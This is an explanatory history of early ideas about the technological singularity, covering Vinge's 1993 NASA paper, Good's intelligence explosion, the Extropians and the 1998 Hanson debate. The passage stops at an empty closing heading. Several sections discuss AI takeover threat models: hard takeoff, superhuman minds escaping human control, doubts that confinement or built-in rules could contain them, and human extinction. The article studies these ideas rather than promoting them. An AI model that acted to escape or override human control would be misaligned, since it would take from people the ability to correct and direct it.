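# Early views of the technological singularity among scientists, futurists and bioethicists, 1993 to 2005

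## What was meant by the technological singularity, and who was discussing it in the 1990s?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical event in which people or their machines create an intelligence greater than any human's, after which earlier models of the future stop working. The name comes from Vernor Vinge, who taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction. He put the term into print in January 1983 and made the full argument in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA symposium. In 2005 the inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the idea to a much larger audience with the book *The Singularity Is Near*.

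Between 1993 and 2005, engineers and futurists disagreed about when the singularity would happen, and some scientists and philosophers doubted that a machine could think at all. Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, wanted scientists to give up certain research, and the bioethicist Leon Kass and the political theorist Francis Fukuyama opposed remaking human beings. Several of these critics hardly mentioned the singularity. They belong to its history mainly because people who expected one counted them as opponents.

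### The metaphor

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops giving usable values. SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity* entry describes a curve that veers off towards infinity. A simple example is 1/*x*, which grows without limit as *x* shrinks towards zero and has no value at zero. Physicists also use the word for the centre of a black hole, where, according to their equations, all the mass is squeezed into a vanishingly small volume. The Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, explained Vinge's usage by citing Stephen Hawking's remark that at such a point the laws of science and the ability to predict would both break down.

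The metaphor contains two ideas, runaway growth and failed prediction, and Vinge cared about the second. In *Singular Visionary*, an interview for *Wired* magazine, Kelly (1995) asked him what a function going to infinity had to do with culture. Vinge called his claim "very narrow". He argued that if people ever build machines as smart as themselves, smarter machines will soon follow, and nobody can know what happens after that. This claim doesn't require anything to become infinite, and his nearest comparison was the rise of humans among the animals.

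Other writers took the infinity literally. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, reconstructed their reasoning from a 1985 article by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff and a 1996 one by Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a young writer on the subject. Suppose computer speed doubles after every two years of design work, and suppose the designers are themselves programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The designers now work twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months, the fourth three. The total time is

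2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years,

and on paper an infinite number of doublings fits inside it. Physics forbids the last part, as Chalmers pointed out, though he thought speed might still go far beyond the human level before it hit a limit.

Moore's law, the observed regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, describes steady exponential growth, which contains no singularity in the mathematical sense. If the count doubles every two years, a chip with one million transistors has a successor with 32 million after ten years and about a billion after twenty, and the count remains finite at every later date. A singularity would require the doubling time to shorten, and in the 1990s argument this would happen because machines took over the design work. People who cited Moore's law as if it alone implied a singularity (and used the name loosely for any growth in computing power) left out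 this part of the argument.

Chalmers found at least three uses of the word "singularity". Loosely, it meant technological change so fast that its results are unpredictable. Strictly, it meant speed and intelligence going to infinity. He took the core sense to be an intermediate one, in which machines design better machines, which then design better ones again. Vinge's sense overlaps with this core sense but is wider, since he also allowed for superhuman intelligence in computer networks or in improved human brains.

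### Von Neumann, Good and the *Omni* column

Stanislaw Ulam (1958) used the word earlier in *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, a long obituary of his friend, the mathematician, for the American Mathematical Society. He recalled a conversation about how technology and ways of living were changing ever faster, as if heading for "some essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form.

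Later writers have relied heavily on that sentence, but it is not certain whether "singularity" was von Neumann's word or Ulam's. Ulam put von Neumann's previous remark, about human interests drifting away from science, in quotation marks, but gave this one as a summary of a conversation. In a letter to Robert Oppenheimer, Ulam (1957) had described the first draft as "written in haste". The sentence also does not mention thinking machines, and Vinge read it as a remark about ordinary progress. Von Neumann discussed machines that improve on themselves elsewhere. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of such ideas, quotes lectures from 1949 in which von Neumann said that above a certain level of complexity, automata could build others more complex than themselves and the process could become "explosive".

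According to the same timeline, Alan Turing warned in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers, and the British statistician I. J. Good used the word "explosion" in 1959. Good's fuller version, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), became the standard one. He opened by declaring that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He defined this as a machine that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever, and expected the first one to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry". Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could do the same in turn. An "intelligence explosion" would follow, leaving human intelligence far behind.

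Good added that the first such machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Vinge included this proviso when he quoted the passage, but Chalmers ended his quotation just before it. Good thought the machine would more likely than not arrive within the twentieth century. According to Chalmers, few people appreciated the article at the time, although Good was an eminent academic.

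Good's argument depends on the assumption that intelligence is a single thing, that a machine can have more of it, and that a more intelligent mind can always find the next improvement. Later sceptics challenged this assumption. Good gave no measurement to support it, and in 1965 he could hardly have had one.

Vinge came to the subject from fiction. In a 2001 interview, excerpted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, he recalled first using the phrase on a scientific panel in 1982. His piece of about 900 words in *Omni*, a monthly magazine that mixed popular science with science fiction, followed in January 1983. Vinge wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". As evidence, he wrote that science-fiction writers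 could no longer extrapolate realistically to an interstellar future. Anyone setting a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to slow progress enough for the world to stay intelligible.

Writers disagree about who deserves credit for the concept. *The Politics of Transhumanism* (Hughes 2002) dates it to Vinge's 1993 paper, which is ten years too late. The novelist and critic Damien Broderick (2012) complained that scholars deny Vinge due credit by citing von Neumann and Good. A fair division would credit Ulam's obituary of von Neumann with the first printed use of the word in roughly this setting, Good with the mechanism, and Vinge with joining the two and saying that the future beyond the singularity is unknowable because something other than us will be making it.

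The meaning began to shift almost at once. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction cites a 1989 story by Marc Stiegler in the magazine *Analog*, where "Singularity" means a time when change comes too fast for people to keep up. This is von Neumann's idea again, without the superhuman mind. By 1994 the small magazine *Science Fiction Eye* could make fun of believers who thought it pointless to work in "doomed" industries such as microelectronics.

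### Four more terms, and three separate worries

Newcomers usually learned about the singularity together with other proposals, including uploading and molecular nanotechnology. *Uploading* means copying a person's mind into a computer. *The Tomorrow People* (McClellan, 1995), an article in the London *Observer* about Californian enthusiasts, describes a man who planned to live mostly as data and to keep several bodies and several copies of himself. The engineer Eric Drexler proposed *molecular nanotechnology*, in which machines would build objects molecule by molecule, possibly including copies of themselves. McClellan's example was molecule-sized robots that clean a patient's arteries.

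*Enhancement* is the use of medicine or technology to improve healthy people, whereas therapy treats illness. A memory drug is therapy for someone with dementia and enhancement for a healthy student before an exam. *Transhumanism* is the view that people may and should use technology to overcome their biological limits. A transhumanist would see ageing as a problem for engineers to solve.

This list raises three fears. The first is that machines will surpass human minds and people will lose control of the future. The second is that people will alter their own bodies and brains until something valuable in human life is gone. The third is that self-copying technology, whether a nanomachine or an engineered germ, will spread beyond anyone's control.

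An argument about one of these often doesn't apply to the others. A germ copies itself without any intelligence, so proof that computers cannot think would not protect anyone from a dangerous germ. A drug that doubled the human lifespan would raise every question Kass asked, even if computers never improved again. And a superhuman machine could appear even if nobody had ever altered a human gene.

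Contemporaries still often treated the three as one. Hughes, a transhumanist sympathiser who taught public policy at Trinity College in Connecticut, reported that many of the movement's members saw the singularity as a rupture caused by "some confluence of genetic, cybernetic and nano technologies". He cited an early 2002 poll of one transhumanist email list that asked about the next breakthrough to reshape humanity's future. The average expected year was 2017. Most of those who expected a singularity thought it would come from computing or AI, a medical breakthrough or an advance in nanotechnology, so the word had come to mean almost any large upheaval. Joy grouped genetics, nanotechnology and robotics under the abbreviation GNR.

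There was some reason for this, since Vinge himself listed biological improvement of the brain among the routes to superhuman intelligence. But the ideas can be separated. In *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that superintelligence, molecular nanotechnology or uploading could each transform the human condition, and that transhumanism does not depend on any of them being feasible.

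### Who was talking, and to whom

The futurists and engineers were few and mostly knew one another's work. Besides Vinge, they included Drexler, whose *Engines of Creation* appeared in 1986; Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University who wrote *Mind Children* (1988); and Kurzweil, already known for his reading machines and synthesisers. Vinge's 1993 paper reached readers outside NASA through *Whole Earth Review*, a magazine rooted in the Californian counterculture, and through free copies on the internet. *Wired*, the magazine of the new internet industry, brought these ideas to people who worked or invested in technology.

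Much of the early discussion took place among the Extropians. Their founder, Max More (born Max O'Connor), was a philosophy graduate from England who had moved to Los Angeles. He and a fellow student who wrote as T. O. Morrow started the magazine *Extropy* in 1988. The title was their word for the opposite of entropy, the measure of disorder in physics. An email list followed in 1991 and the Extropy Institute in 1992. More's principles called for boundless expansion, self-transformation and "spontaneous order", by which he meant markets in place of government. According to *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ*, an Extropian reading list included Drexler and Moravec as well as Ayn Rand's novel *Atlas Shrugged*.

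The group was tiny. *The Extropian Creed* puts the magazine's first print run at 50 copies. In March 1995 McClellan counted about 360 paid-up members and another 500 people following the email list, and More told him that the institute was just scraping by. Its guest speakers were better known than its members. Moravec gave the keynote at the first conference, in 1994, and Drexler also spoke there. More (1997), in *Extropy Institute information*, named Marvin Minsky of MIT, one of the founders of AI research, as keynote speaker of the second. Hughes credits a 1994 *Wired* article by the journalist Ed Regis with making the group widely visible. The poll of early 2002 found that more than 80% of the list's readers were male and more than half were under thirty.

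The email list is difficult for historians to use because subscribers had agreed to keep the early discussions private. Muehlhauser found that many ideas that Bostrom, Yudkowsky and others later published had first come up there. The surviving public material from those years is largely magazine pieces and reporters' descriptions of handshakes and odd names.

The sceptical scientists and philosophers wrote in academic journals and in books for the educated public. Most argued that a computer could not match or possess a human mind, and their arguments bore on the singularity only because it seemed to need such a computer. Chalmers names five of these critics. The works he cites by J. R. Lucas (1961), Hubert Dreyfus (1972), John Searle (1980) and Ned Block (1981) came out before the *Omni* column, so they cannot have been replies to it. For the fifth, the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose,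 he cites a work of 1994, though Vinge was already mentioning Penrose's arguments in 1993. Academics rarely discussed the singularity directly. Chalmers mentions as exceptions the symposia on superintelligent machines that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter organised at Indiana University in 1999 and at Stanford in 2000.

The bioethicists and political thinkers had influence in government. Kass attacked human cloning in *The New Republic*, a political weekly read in Washington, and later wrote for *The New Atlantis*, a quarterly on technology and society that began in 2003. President George W. Bush made him chairman of the President's Council on Bioethics, on which Fukuyama also sat. They wrote mainly about the human body and said very little about artificial intelligence. Joy, an engineer, belonged to none of these circles. He largely believed the futurists' forecasts and was frightened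 by them.

In 2001 the Extropians announced a political action group against people they called neo-Luddites, after the English machine-breakers of the 1810s. Hughes quotes a report of the launch that listed opponents ranging from Joy to Greenpeace and the Green party. By then the label covered both people who feared intelligent machines and people who objected to genetically modified crops.

### Chronology, 1983 to 2005

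| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1983 | Vinge names the singularity in *Omni* |
| 1986 | Drexler publishes *Engines of Creation* |
| 1988 | Moravec publishes *Mind Children*; the first issue of *Extropy* appears |
| 1991 | The Extropians start their email list |
| 1993 | Vinge presents his paper at the NASA symposium; *Whole Earth Review* prints a version |
| 1994 | The Extropy Institute holds its first conference; *Wired* profiles the group |
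| 1997 | Kass writes against cloning in *The New Republic*; Bostrom organises the World Transhumanist Association, a broader and less libertarian body |
| 1999 | Kurzweil publishes *The Age of Spiritual Machines*; Hofstadter holds the Indiana symposium |
| 2000 | *Wired* publishes Joy's essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" |
| 2001 | Bush chooses Kass to lead his bioethics council |
| 2002 | Fukuyama publishes *Our Posthuman Future* |
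| 2003 | *The New Atlantis* begins publication |
| 2004 | Fukuyama attacks transhumanism in *Foreign Policy* |
| 2005 | Kurzweil publishes *The Singularity Is Near* |

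## What did Vernor Vinge argue in 1993?

Vinge predicted in 1993 that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He presented his paper at the end of March, at a two-day symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center sponsored in Westlake, Ohio. According to the catalogue record, NASA's *Vision 21* (1993), the symposium aimed to stimulate the thinking needed to explore and develop space over the next thousand years. The organisers invited Vinge because they wanted keynote speakers known in two different fields, according to the foreword of the proceedings, NASA's *Vision-21* (1993).

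### From faster hardware to a runaway

Vinge listed four ways in which superhuman intelligence might arise. Engineers might build computers that are "awake" and cleverer than people. A large computer network, together with its users, might wake up as a single mind. The link between a person and a computer might become so close that the user would count as superhumanly intelligent. Or biologists might find ways to improve the human brain. Having several routes made him more confident that superhuman intelligence would arise, since any one of them would be enough.

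That reasoning works best when the routes can fail separately, but these mostly can't, because all four would suffer if computer chips stopped improving. Vinge wrote that the first three depend largely on better computer hardware. In *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2013), a reprint with notes he had written in 2003, he added that the biological route also depends on it, though indirectly.

Vinge also based his date largely on hardware, where progress had followed an "amazingly steady curve" for decades. He expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had already been promising this for thirty years, so Vinge named specific years to keep his deadline from moving. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. That window, which in late 2026 still has four years to run, is less precise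 than it looks because he attached no probability to it and did not say which route would come first. He gave a longer estimate when Kelly interviewed him two years later, saying that the singularity would happen within fifty years if his ideas were true.

Vinge expected any superhuman intelligence, including a network or an enhanced person, to set off the kind of runaway that Good had described, with each advance bringing the next one sooner. He supported this with a comparison to evolution. Animals adapt mostly at the pace of natural selection. A species that moves into a cold region grows thicker fur over many generations, while a person can imagine the winter beforehand and sew a coat. Vinge thought that running such "what if" experiments in their heads let humans solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection. He argued that machines that ran the experiments even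 faster would differ from us as much as we differ from the lower animals.

The comparison is a good reason to expect faster thinking to produce faster invention, but it doesn't show how much faster. An imagined experiment helps only if the thinker already knows enough about the world to get the right answer. A chemist who lacks that knowledge has to run the experiment in a laboratory, and thinking faster doesn't speed up the reaction. Vinge did not discuss this limit in the paper, though he admitted that for the weeks after the event he had "only analogies to point to".

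At the symposium's closing panel, which NASA printed in transcript, the engineer and science-fiction writer Geoffrey Landis raised the old objection that nobody can design something cleverer than himself. Vinge answered that this is true if "design" means understanding the product as well as a carpenter understands a cabinet. But he said programmers on the largest systems were already working differently. They set their tools to generate partial solutions, kept the ones that worked and did more of the same. He said the makers of a thinking machine would not understand it, just as parents don't understand their children. In the paper, he also predicted that the decisive event would probably surprise even the researchers responsible, who would think they were "just tweaking some parameters".

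### How far the computers of 1992 were from a brain

The paper's figures on hardware come from a workshop called "How We Will Build a Machine that Thinks", which the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines Corporation held in August 1992. Vinge reported that most participants agreed with Moravec that hardware parity, the point at which a computer performs as many operations per second as a human brain is estimated to perform, was ten to forty years away. A minority thought the largest machines of 1992 were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Others suspected that a single neuron does far more computing than most people believed, in which case the gap might be a factor of ten billion.

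Vinge did not convert these gaps into dates, but the arithmetic is short. If the brain is *G* times as powerful as the computer, and computing power doubles every *D* years, parity comes after

*D* × log₂ *G* years.

He gave no doubling time either, so the estimates here use 18 months. At that rate, closing a thousandfold gap takes about 10 doublings, or 15 years, which puts parity in 2007. A gap of ten billion times takes about 33 doublings, or 50 years, which moves parity to 2042. The table also includes a middle case and a slower rate.

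| Gap in 1992 | Doublings needed | Parity if power doubles every 18 months | Parity if it doubles every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times | 10 | 2007 | 2012 |
| 1 million times | 20 | 2022 | 2032 |
| 10 billion times | 33 | 2042 | 2058 |

Each extra factor of ten in the brain estimate adds about five years at the faster rate. Vinge's window of 2005 to 2030 corresponds to a gap of a factor of roughly 400 to 40 million. Someone could therefore fully accept the hardware trend and still put parity twelve years after the window closed if they held a different view of what goes on inside a neuron, a question nobody in 1993 could settle. Dates varied at the symposium too. The note-taker at Moravec's workshop recorded a prediction that machines would overtake humans between 2030 and 2050, in a summary that NASA included in the proceedings.

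Vinge expected the software to be "a tricky process" with many false starts, and concluded that self-aware machines would probably arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain. If the programmers needed a hundred times the brain's power, the table's date of 2007 would become 2017. He also predicted that critics of machine intelligence would "have good press" until the hardware was ready. This was a fair point about timing, but it meant that nobody could tell from years of disappointing AI research whether he was wrong.

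### What would count against him

Vinge thought the singularity might never happen if the gap was ten orders of magnitude, or if Penrose or Searle was right that a computer cannot have a mind. Chips were becoming so complex that engineers needed more and more automation to design the next generation. If they could not automate enough of that work, he expected the hardware curves to begin to level off in the early 2000s. The last row of the table is therefore too optimistic, because by his own reasoning the doublings might have stopped long before 2042.

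A weakness in Vinge's forecast is that he relied on the hardware trend to show that clever machines were coming, but also thought the trend needed increasingly clever machines to continue. Progress in hardware and machine intelligence could sustain each other for thirty years, or both could stall.

If hardware improvements stalled, people would have very powerful computers and superb signal processing, but nothing would ever "wake up" and there would be no runaway growth in intelligence. Vinge thought this would probably look like a golden age, and also like the end of progress. The biologist Gunther Stent had predicted something similar in 1969, and had said that transhuman intelligence would upset his prediction. An observer could use published chip data to check whether hardware had levelled off, but "waking up" is much harder to check, since Vinge never defined it and a machine might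 outperform every expert without anyone agreeing that it was awake.

Ten years later, in his 2003 notes, Vinge decided that he had missed the best objection, which was that people might build hardware with all the raw power they needed and still be unable to organise it into a superhuman mind. He put this as a half-joking law, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", which says that the maximum effectiveness of a software system grows only with the logarithm of its hardware's effectiveness. Taken literally, the law means that hardware that doubles every 18 months would yield software that improves by only a fixed amount every 18 months. Going from a thousandfold to a millionfold improvement in hardware would only double the gain in software. Vinge offered no data for the law, but it led him to watch whether large software projects succeeded and whether engineers could apply methods from biology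 to massively parallel machines.

### Why he thought nobody could stop it

Vinge argued that if the singularity can happen, it will, even if every government understands the threat and is "in deadly fear of it". Every advance in automation gives its owner a competitive advantage in business, war or even art, so banning such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first". Fear would not stop governments from pursuing them, because a frightened government has more reason to worry about what its rivals are building.

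Vinge's argument is strong against a ban by one country but weaker against a ban by all countries. He did not consider whether governments could inspect one another's laboratories, or whether superhuman intelligence might require equipment too large to hide. His one example of a prohibition came from Frank Herbert's novel *Dune*, where the law forbids making a machine in the likeness of a human mind. He also doubted that either confinement or built-in rules would make a superhuman machine safe.

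Vinge thought competition would shape the machines as well. On the NASA panel, Myron Krueger, a pioneer of virtual reality, suspected that computers would cooperate unless people programmed them to compete. Vinge replied that the first successful robots would probably come from builders with a motive to make them competitive.

Vinge argued in the paper that humans could choose some of the singularity's initial conditions because they would start it, just as small things start even the largest avalanche. He conceded that the right nudge might not be obvious. In 2003 he added that planning might make a difference only in a "soft takeoff", a transition lasting decades or longer. In a "hard takeoff", superhuman control would arrive within a few hundred hours. He most feared a hard takeoff at the end of an arms race between two states.

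### Weak and strong superhumanity

Vinge complained that most speculation about superhuman minds imagined people who think very fast. He called this *weak superhumanity*. His example was a mind running a million times faster than those around it, which would live through a year in about half a minute of our time. Vinge guessed that it would "burn out" within a few weeks of our time, or tens of thousands of years of its own.

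A mind with *strong superhumanity* would differ from a human mind in kind as well as in speed. Vinge admitted that he could not describe the difference precisely, but he compared it to the difference between a human and a dog. A dog's mind run at enormous speed for a thousand years of dog life would probably still have no human insight, though the result might be different if someone first rewired it cleverly. In his closest attempt at a description, Vinge said that strongly superhuman minds would exchange thoughts at rates far beyond speech or writing, and that parts of a self could be copied, merged, enlarged or shrunk to suit the problem.

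Vinge's claim that the future is unknowable depends on this distinction between weakly and strongly superhuman minds. A weakly superhuman engineer might do ten thousand years of engineering in a week, which would be overwhelming, but a patient human could in principle follow the work afterwards. Only a strongly superhuman mind would have thoughts that no human could follow at any speed. Yet the paper's explanation of why progress should accelerate is mostly about running simulations faster, and speed alone yields only the weak kind. Vinge relied on the dog analogy and the hope that fast minds would learn to redesign themselves to support the step from weak to strong.

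### Intelligence amplification

About a third of the paper covers *intelligence amplification*, or IA, the term Vinge used for raising human ability with computers, networks or brain interfaces instead of building a separate artificial mind. He thought IA was very likely a much easier way to reach superhumanity than AI. Evolution had already solved the hardest problems in the human brain, so building on the brain should be simpler than understanding it and then reproducing it in a machine. Much of this work was already under way without anyone noticing. He thought that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test.

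Vinge wanted researchers to see that work on interfaces and networks could be as profound as AI. He proposed that chess tournaments admit teams of humans and computers, which might do for intelligence amplification (IA) what computer entrants had done for AI. He also proposed that programmers design tools in which the user guides the machine as much as the machine informs the user. He thought the internet was advancing fastest and might bring about the singularity before anything else did. He believed that computer systems in 1993 would already have collapsed under their own complexity without the advice that administrators gave one another on Usenet, a network of discussion groups.

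Vinge thought brain interfaces were further off. A link carrying only 100 bits per second would help stroke patients who otherwise had to pick words from menus. A connection to the optic nerve might carry a million bits per second, but surgeons would have to place a huge web of electrodes very precisely, and simply pushing a grid into an adult brain "certainly won't do it". He therefore suggested experiments on animal embryos, whose brains might grow around the electrodes.

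Vinge had hoped that intelligence amplification (IA) would be a safer route to the singularity, because people would take part in the change instead of watching it. After reviewing his proposals, he could say only that they "may give us more options". One of his informal reviewers pointed out that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Vinge added that humans evolved over millions of years to treat competition as deadly, and an amplified human would keep those instincts. A machine built from scratch need not have them and might be gentler, contrary to the usual intuition that a successor descended from us would be on our side.

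Vinge returned to the problem in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005* (2005), where he credited his friend Mike Gannis with a good case for fearing IA on these grounds. Since nobody could ban secret military research, Vinge wanted to encourage public research and spread its benefits to as many people as possible. In notes for another talk, Vinge (2010) wrote that extreme IA would not be especially safe if it came abruptly, because humans are "naturally bloody-minded", but that it might also come gradually.

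### Was he an enthusiast?

Vinge's 1993 paper is much gloomier about the singularity than many of his enthusiastic readers were. He wrote that the era after humans could be "pretty bad" and named the physical extinction of the human race as one possibility. He argued that Good's ultraintelligent machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He also repeated Drexler's remark about nanotechnology that governments with such powers might decide they no longer needed citizens.

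Vinge thought that extinction might not be the scariest outcome, and he drew a comparison with the way people treat animals. Large minds would still have uses for minds of roughly human ability, such as running devices or handling routine work inside the larger mind. Some of these lesser minds would only process signals. Others might be very like people, except for a single-minded "dedication" that would put them in a mental hospital today. None of them might be flesh and blood, but they might be the closest thing to human beings left.

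Vinge offered only one counterweight to these dangers, a rule he remembered from Good that we should treat our inferiors as we would like our superiors to treat us. He liked the rule but could not find where Good had stated it. He reported that most of his friends didn't believe in it, since it is hard to say what a superior being would gain by being kind. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), the version for *Whole Earth Review*, is bleaker because it leaves out the rule but keeps the passages on extinction and captive minds.

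Vinge was troubled even by the best case, in which people became their own successors and lived as long as the universe lasted. He wrote that a mind that never grew would come to resemble "a repeating tape loop" after a few thousand years, while one that did grow would eventually have little in common with the person it started from. In his interview with Kelly, he compared this change to tipping a thimble of indigo dye into a bathtub, then into a swimming pool, and at last into the Atlantic. He also told Kelly that technology was close to being out of control, but that it belonged to the "development and beauty and order in the universe". The paper ends by suggesting that the new era would be too different for ordinary ideas of good and evil to fit it.

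### How he judged the idea later

Vinge never withdrew the forecast. In 2003 he still found the window of 2005 to 2030 reasonable, and he repeated it in 2010 when friends asked whether the world was on schedule. By then he still saw the rise of humans as the most recent comparable event, but the Cambrian explosion, when a great variety of complex animals appeared about half a billion years ago, now seemed to him closer to what was happening because many kinds of mind might emerge at once.

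He later became more careful to present the singularity as one possibility among several. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, advised an audience of computer professionals not to accept "a single grand projection" and gave them four scenarios, including the singularity. In September of that year he called it "not at all a sure thing" but the most likely scenario short of catastrophe. Someone who put the chance of catastrophe at 60 per cent and the singularity at 25 could say the same thing.

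Vinge (2007) discusses the alternatives most fully in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, the notes for a public talk in San Francisco that February. The talk starts with the software problem and describes a scenario in which programmers try to exploit ever more powerful hardware, but their largest projects fail so badly that they have to abandon them. Customers then stop paying for faster chips that nobody can use, manufacturers slow down, and Moore's law ends even though no physical barrier is in sight. Research that needs better computers also stagnates. Vinge named this period the "Age of Failed Dreams" and imagined elderly nerds in 2040 wandering around their retirement homes and asking where the singularity was.

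Ordinary dangers remain in such a world, and Vinge sketched three long futures for it. In the first, the nuclear stand-off of the Cold War returns, which he thought could easily destroy civilisation if environmental stress made it worse. In the second, a golden age, population falls peacefully, living standards rise everywhere, and people who live for centuries take a longer view. In the third, which he called the "Wheel of Time", disasters repeatedly knock civilisation down and it recovers each time, unless one kills everybody. He feared that the Wheel of Time was much more plausible than the golden age.

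According to the Long Now Foundation (2007) summary of the talk, Vinge worried most that humanity is running only one experiment, on one planet. He recommended self-sufficient settlements away from Earth, so he wanted any large programme of human spaceflight to begin by cutting the cost of reaching orbit at least tenfold. By his figures, it was then $5,000 to $10,000 a kilogram.

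## What did other futurists accept and reject in Vinge's argument?

Most of the futurists who reviewed Vinge's argument in 1998 agreed that superhuman intelligence was probably coming, but many doubted that it would transform the world in weeks. Most of those who discussed his claim that nobody could know what came next rejected it. Robin Hanson, an economist then at Berkeley, organised the review because conversations about the singularity wandered too widely to test the idea. Hanson (1998) announced in *Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion* that he had asked 34 people for comments of up to 1,500 words and that 13 had responded. Vinge replied to them, and from 6 to 20 September anyone on the Extropians' email list could join in.

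Hanson's introduction, *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, lists everyone he invited to comment. Good, Minsky, Moravec, Drexler and Stent were invited but sent nothing. Hanson did not invite Penrose, Searle or Dreyfus, so the comments came mostly from people who already took thinking machines seriously. Vinge wrote that audiences usually doubted that anyone could build a mind equal to a human's, whereas these critics mostly attacked the word "unknowable". Brin, Broderick and colleagues (2013) reprinted eight of the comments in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*.

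### Bostrom's three claims

Bostrom, then at the London School of Economics, thought that people were using "singularity" for three different claims. *Verticality* is the claim that technology will at some point develop extremely fast. *Superintelligence* is the claim that people will create artificial minds better than their own. *Unpredictability* is the claim that beyond some date nobody can predict anything, except perhaps what follows directly from physics. Vinge seemed to believe all three, but Bostrom couldn't tell which of them belonged to the definition. If machines overtook people during a burst of very fast progress, but a few forecasters had described the outcome fairly well beforehand, then either this would not be a singularity or Vinge would have misdescribed what one is.

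Bostrom agreed that a singularity was one of the likelier futures, but he rejected the claim that nobody could ever predict its results. This claim is stronger than admitting that nobody can predict them yet. If it were true, an engineer choosing between two designs for a superhuman machine would have no grounds for expecting either to turn out better, and nobody would have a reason to try to influence the outcome. This is a serious problem for Vinge, who had written in 1993 that people could choose some of the singularity's initial conditions. That advice makes sense only if they can foresee something about the results.

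Bostrom thought forecasters could predict some of what a superintelligence would do. He expected it to spread through space in a growing sphere, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If several superintelligences competed, forecasters could use economics to predict part of their behaviour, and could predict even more from their values. The makers would decide what a superintelligence wanted, and its technology would let it achieve that, so a forecaster mainly had to work out what the most influential people would want when they built it. Bostrom called this the *track hypothesis*, since the world would follow one of a few tracks towards whatever the chosen value rated highest. A forecaster might know that the world was heading for the greatest possible pleasure, but be unable to calculate what arrangement of matter would produce it.

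Bostrom wrote that the machine would have its makers' values and keep them unless they made a serious mistake. He saw no reason why a very clever machine should rebel and choose a worthier purpose, and noted that even clever people might not tend to do so. A superintelligence could just as well devote itself to turning the universe into as many park benches as possible, though he found it hard to imagine why anyone would build one like that. The example shows that a very intelligent machine need not have good aims. It also exposes a weakness in his forecast, because a programmer could build the bench-maker by accident, and the makers' wishes would then be no help in predicting what it would do. Bostrom mentioned such accidents only briefly in 1998, but made them the central danger in his book *Superintelligence* (2014).

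He also expected superintelligence and molecular nanotechnology to lead to each other. Nanotechnology would make it easy to build hardware more powerful than a brain. Researchers could then develop software on it with neural networks (programs loosely modelled on brain cells that learn from examples), or upload outstanding people and run them at high speed. Vinge agreed that nanotechnology alone would not bring a singularity. In a post preserved in Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), he added that uploading avoids most people's objections to the possibility of superhuman minds, although simple uploads would be only weakly superhuman.

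### Are we goldfish?

Vinge liked to say that people would understand their successors no better than a goldfish understands us. Hanson rejected the idea of a single scale of intelligence on which no creature can understand a much cleverer one. He argued that a goldfish fails to understand people because it cannot think abstractly, whereas human language can express a vast range of claims. He thought that a mind with this ability could understand the general nature of much more capable minds if someone explained it. People working in groups already understand and manage systems too complex for any one member. Hanson thought the future was hard to foresee, as usual, but he saw no absolute barrier to understanding it, and he asked Vinge to rebuke fans who used "unknowable" to shut down discussion.

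Damien Sullivan, another commenter, made a similar point in terms of computing. He suspected that people, given enough time and memory, can follow any reasoning a machine can carry out. A superhuman mind would then differ from ours as a fast computer differs from a slow one, rather than as a computer differs from a wristwatch. This supports Hanson only in principle, because a superhuman proof that took a person ten thousand years to follow would be unknowable in practice. Sullivan also conceded that minds running a thousand times faster than ours might overwhelm us.

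The programmer Hal Finney accepted Vinge's comparison with lower animals but concluded from it that people might predict the few things about superhuman minds that mattered to their own survival. A butterfly knows nothing of human society, but it flies away from large moving animals. This crude model of people works, since some people do catch butterflies, and lice and cockroaches do even better.

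Michael Nielsen, a quantum physicist, pointed out that a useful prediction only has to rate some outcomes as more likely than others. Physics already rules some out. In 1982, two groups of researchers used only facts known since the 1920s to prove that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. Even a superhuman engineer could not build one. Nielsen admitted that such limits are little help in predicting future politics or economics, the subjects most people want to know about.

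Vinge conceded a good deal, now claiming only that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He said he had no "killer argument" against Hanson and had found a more level-headed view increasingly plausible over the previous five or ten years. He imagined a creature whose conscious part was no deeper than a person's but whose intuition was extraordinarily good, because a huge unconscious organisation sorted information for it. People can half imagine such a mind because they also rely on unconscious processes. But his intuition was still that the strong version was right.

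He kept the word "singularity" too, though he agreed with the commenter Peter McCluskey that it wrongly suggests infinity. Michael Lorrey proposed on the list that the singularity was really a horizon, which would recede as people grew cleverer. Vinge answered that the horizon comparison assumes the traveller stays the same person. He compared the change to an embryo becoming a child. Someone could call the child an enhanced embryo, but the difference is so large that the phrase explains very little.

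### Weeks or decades?

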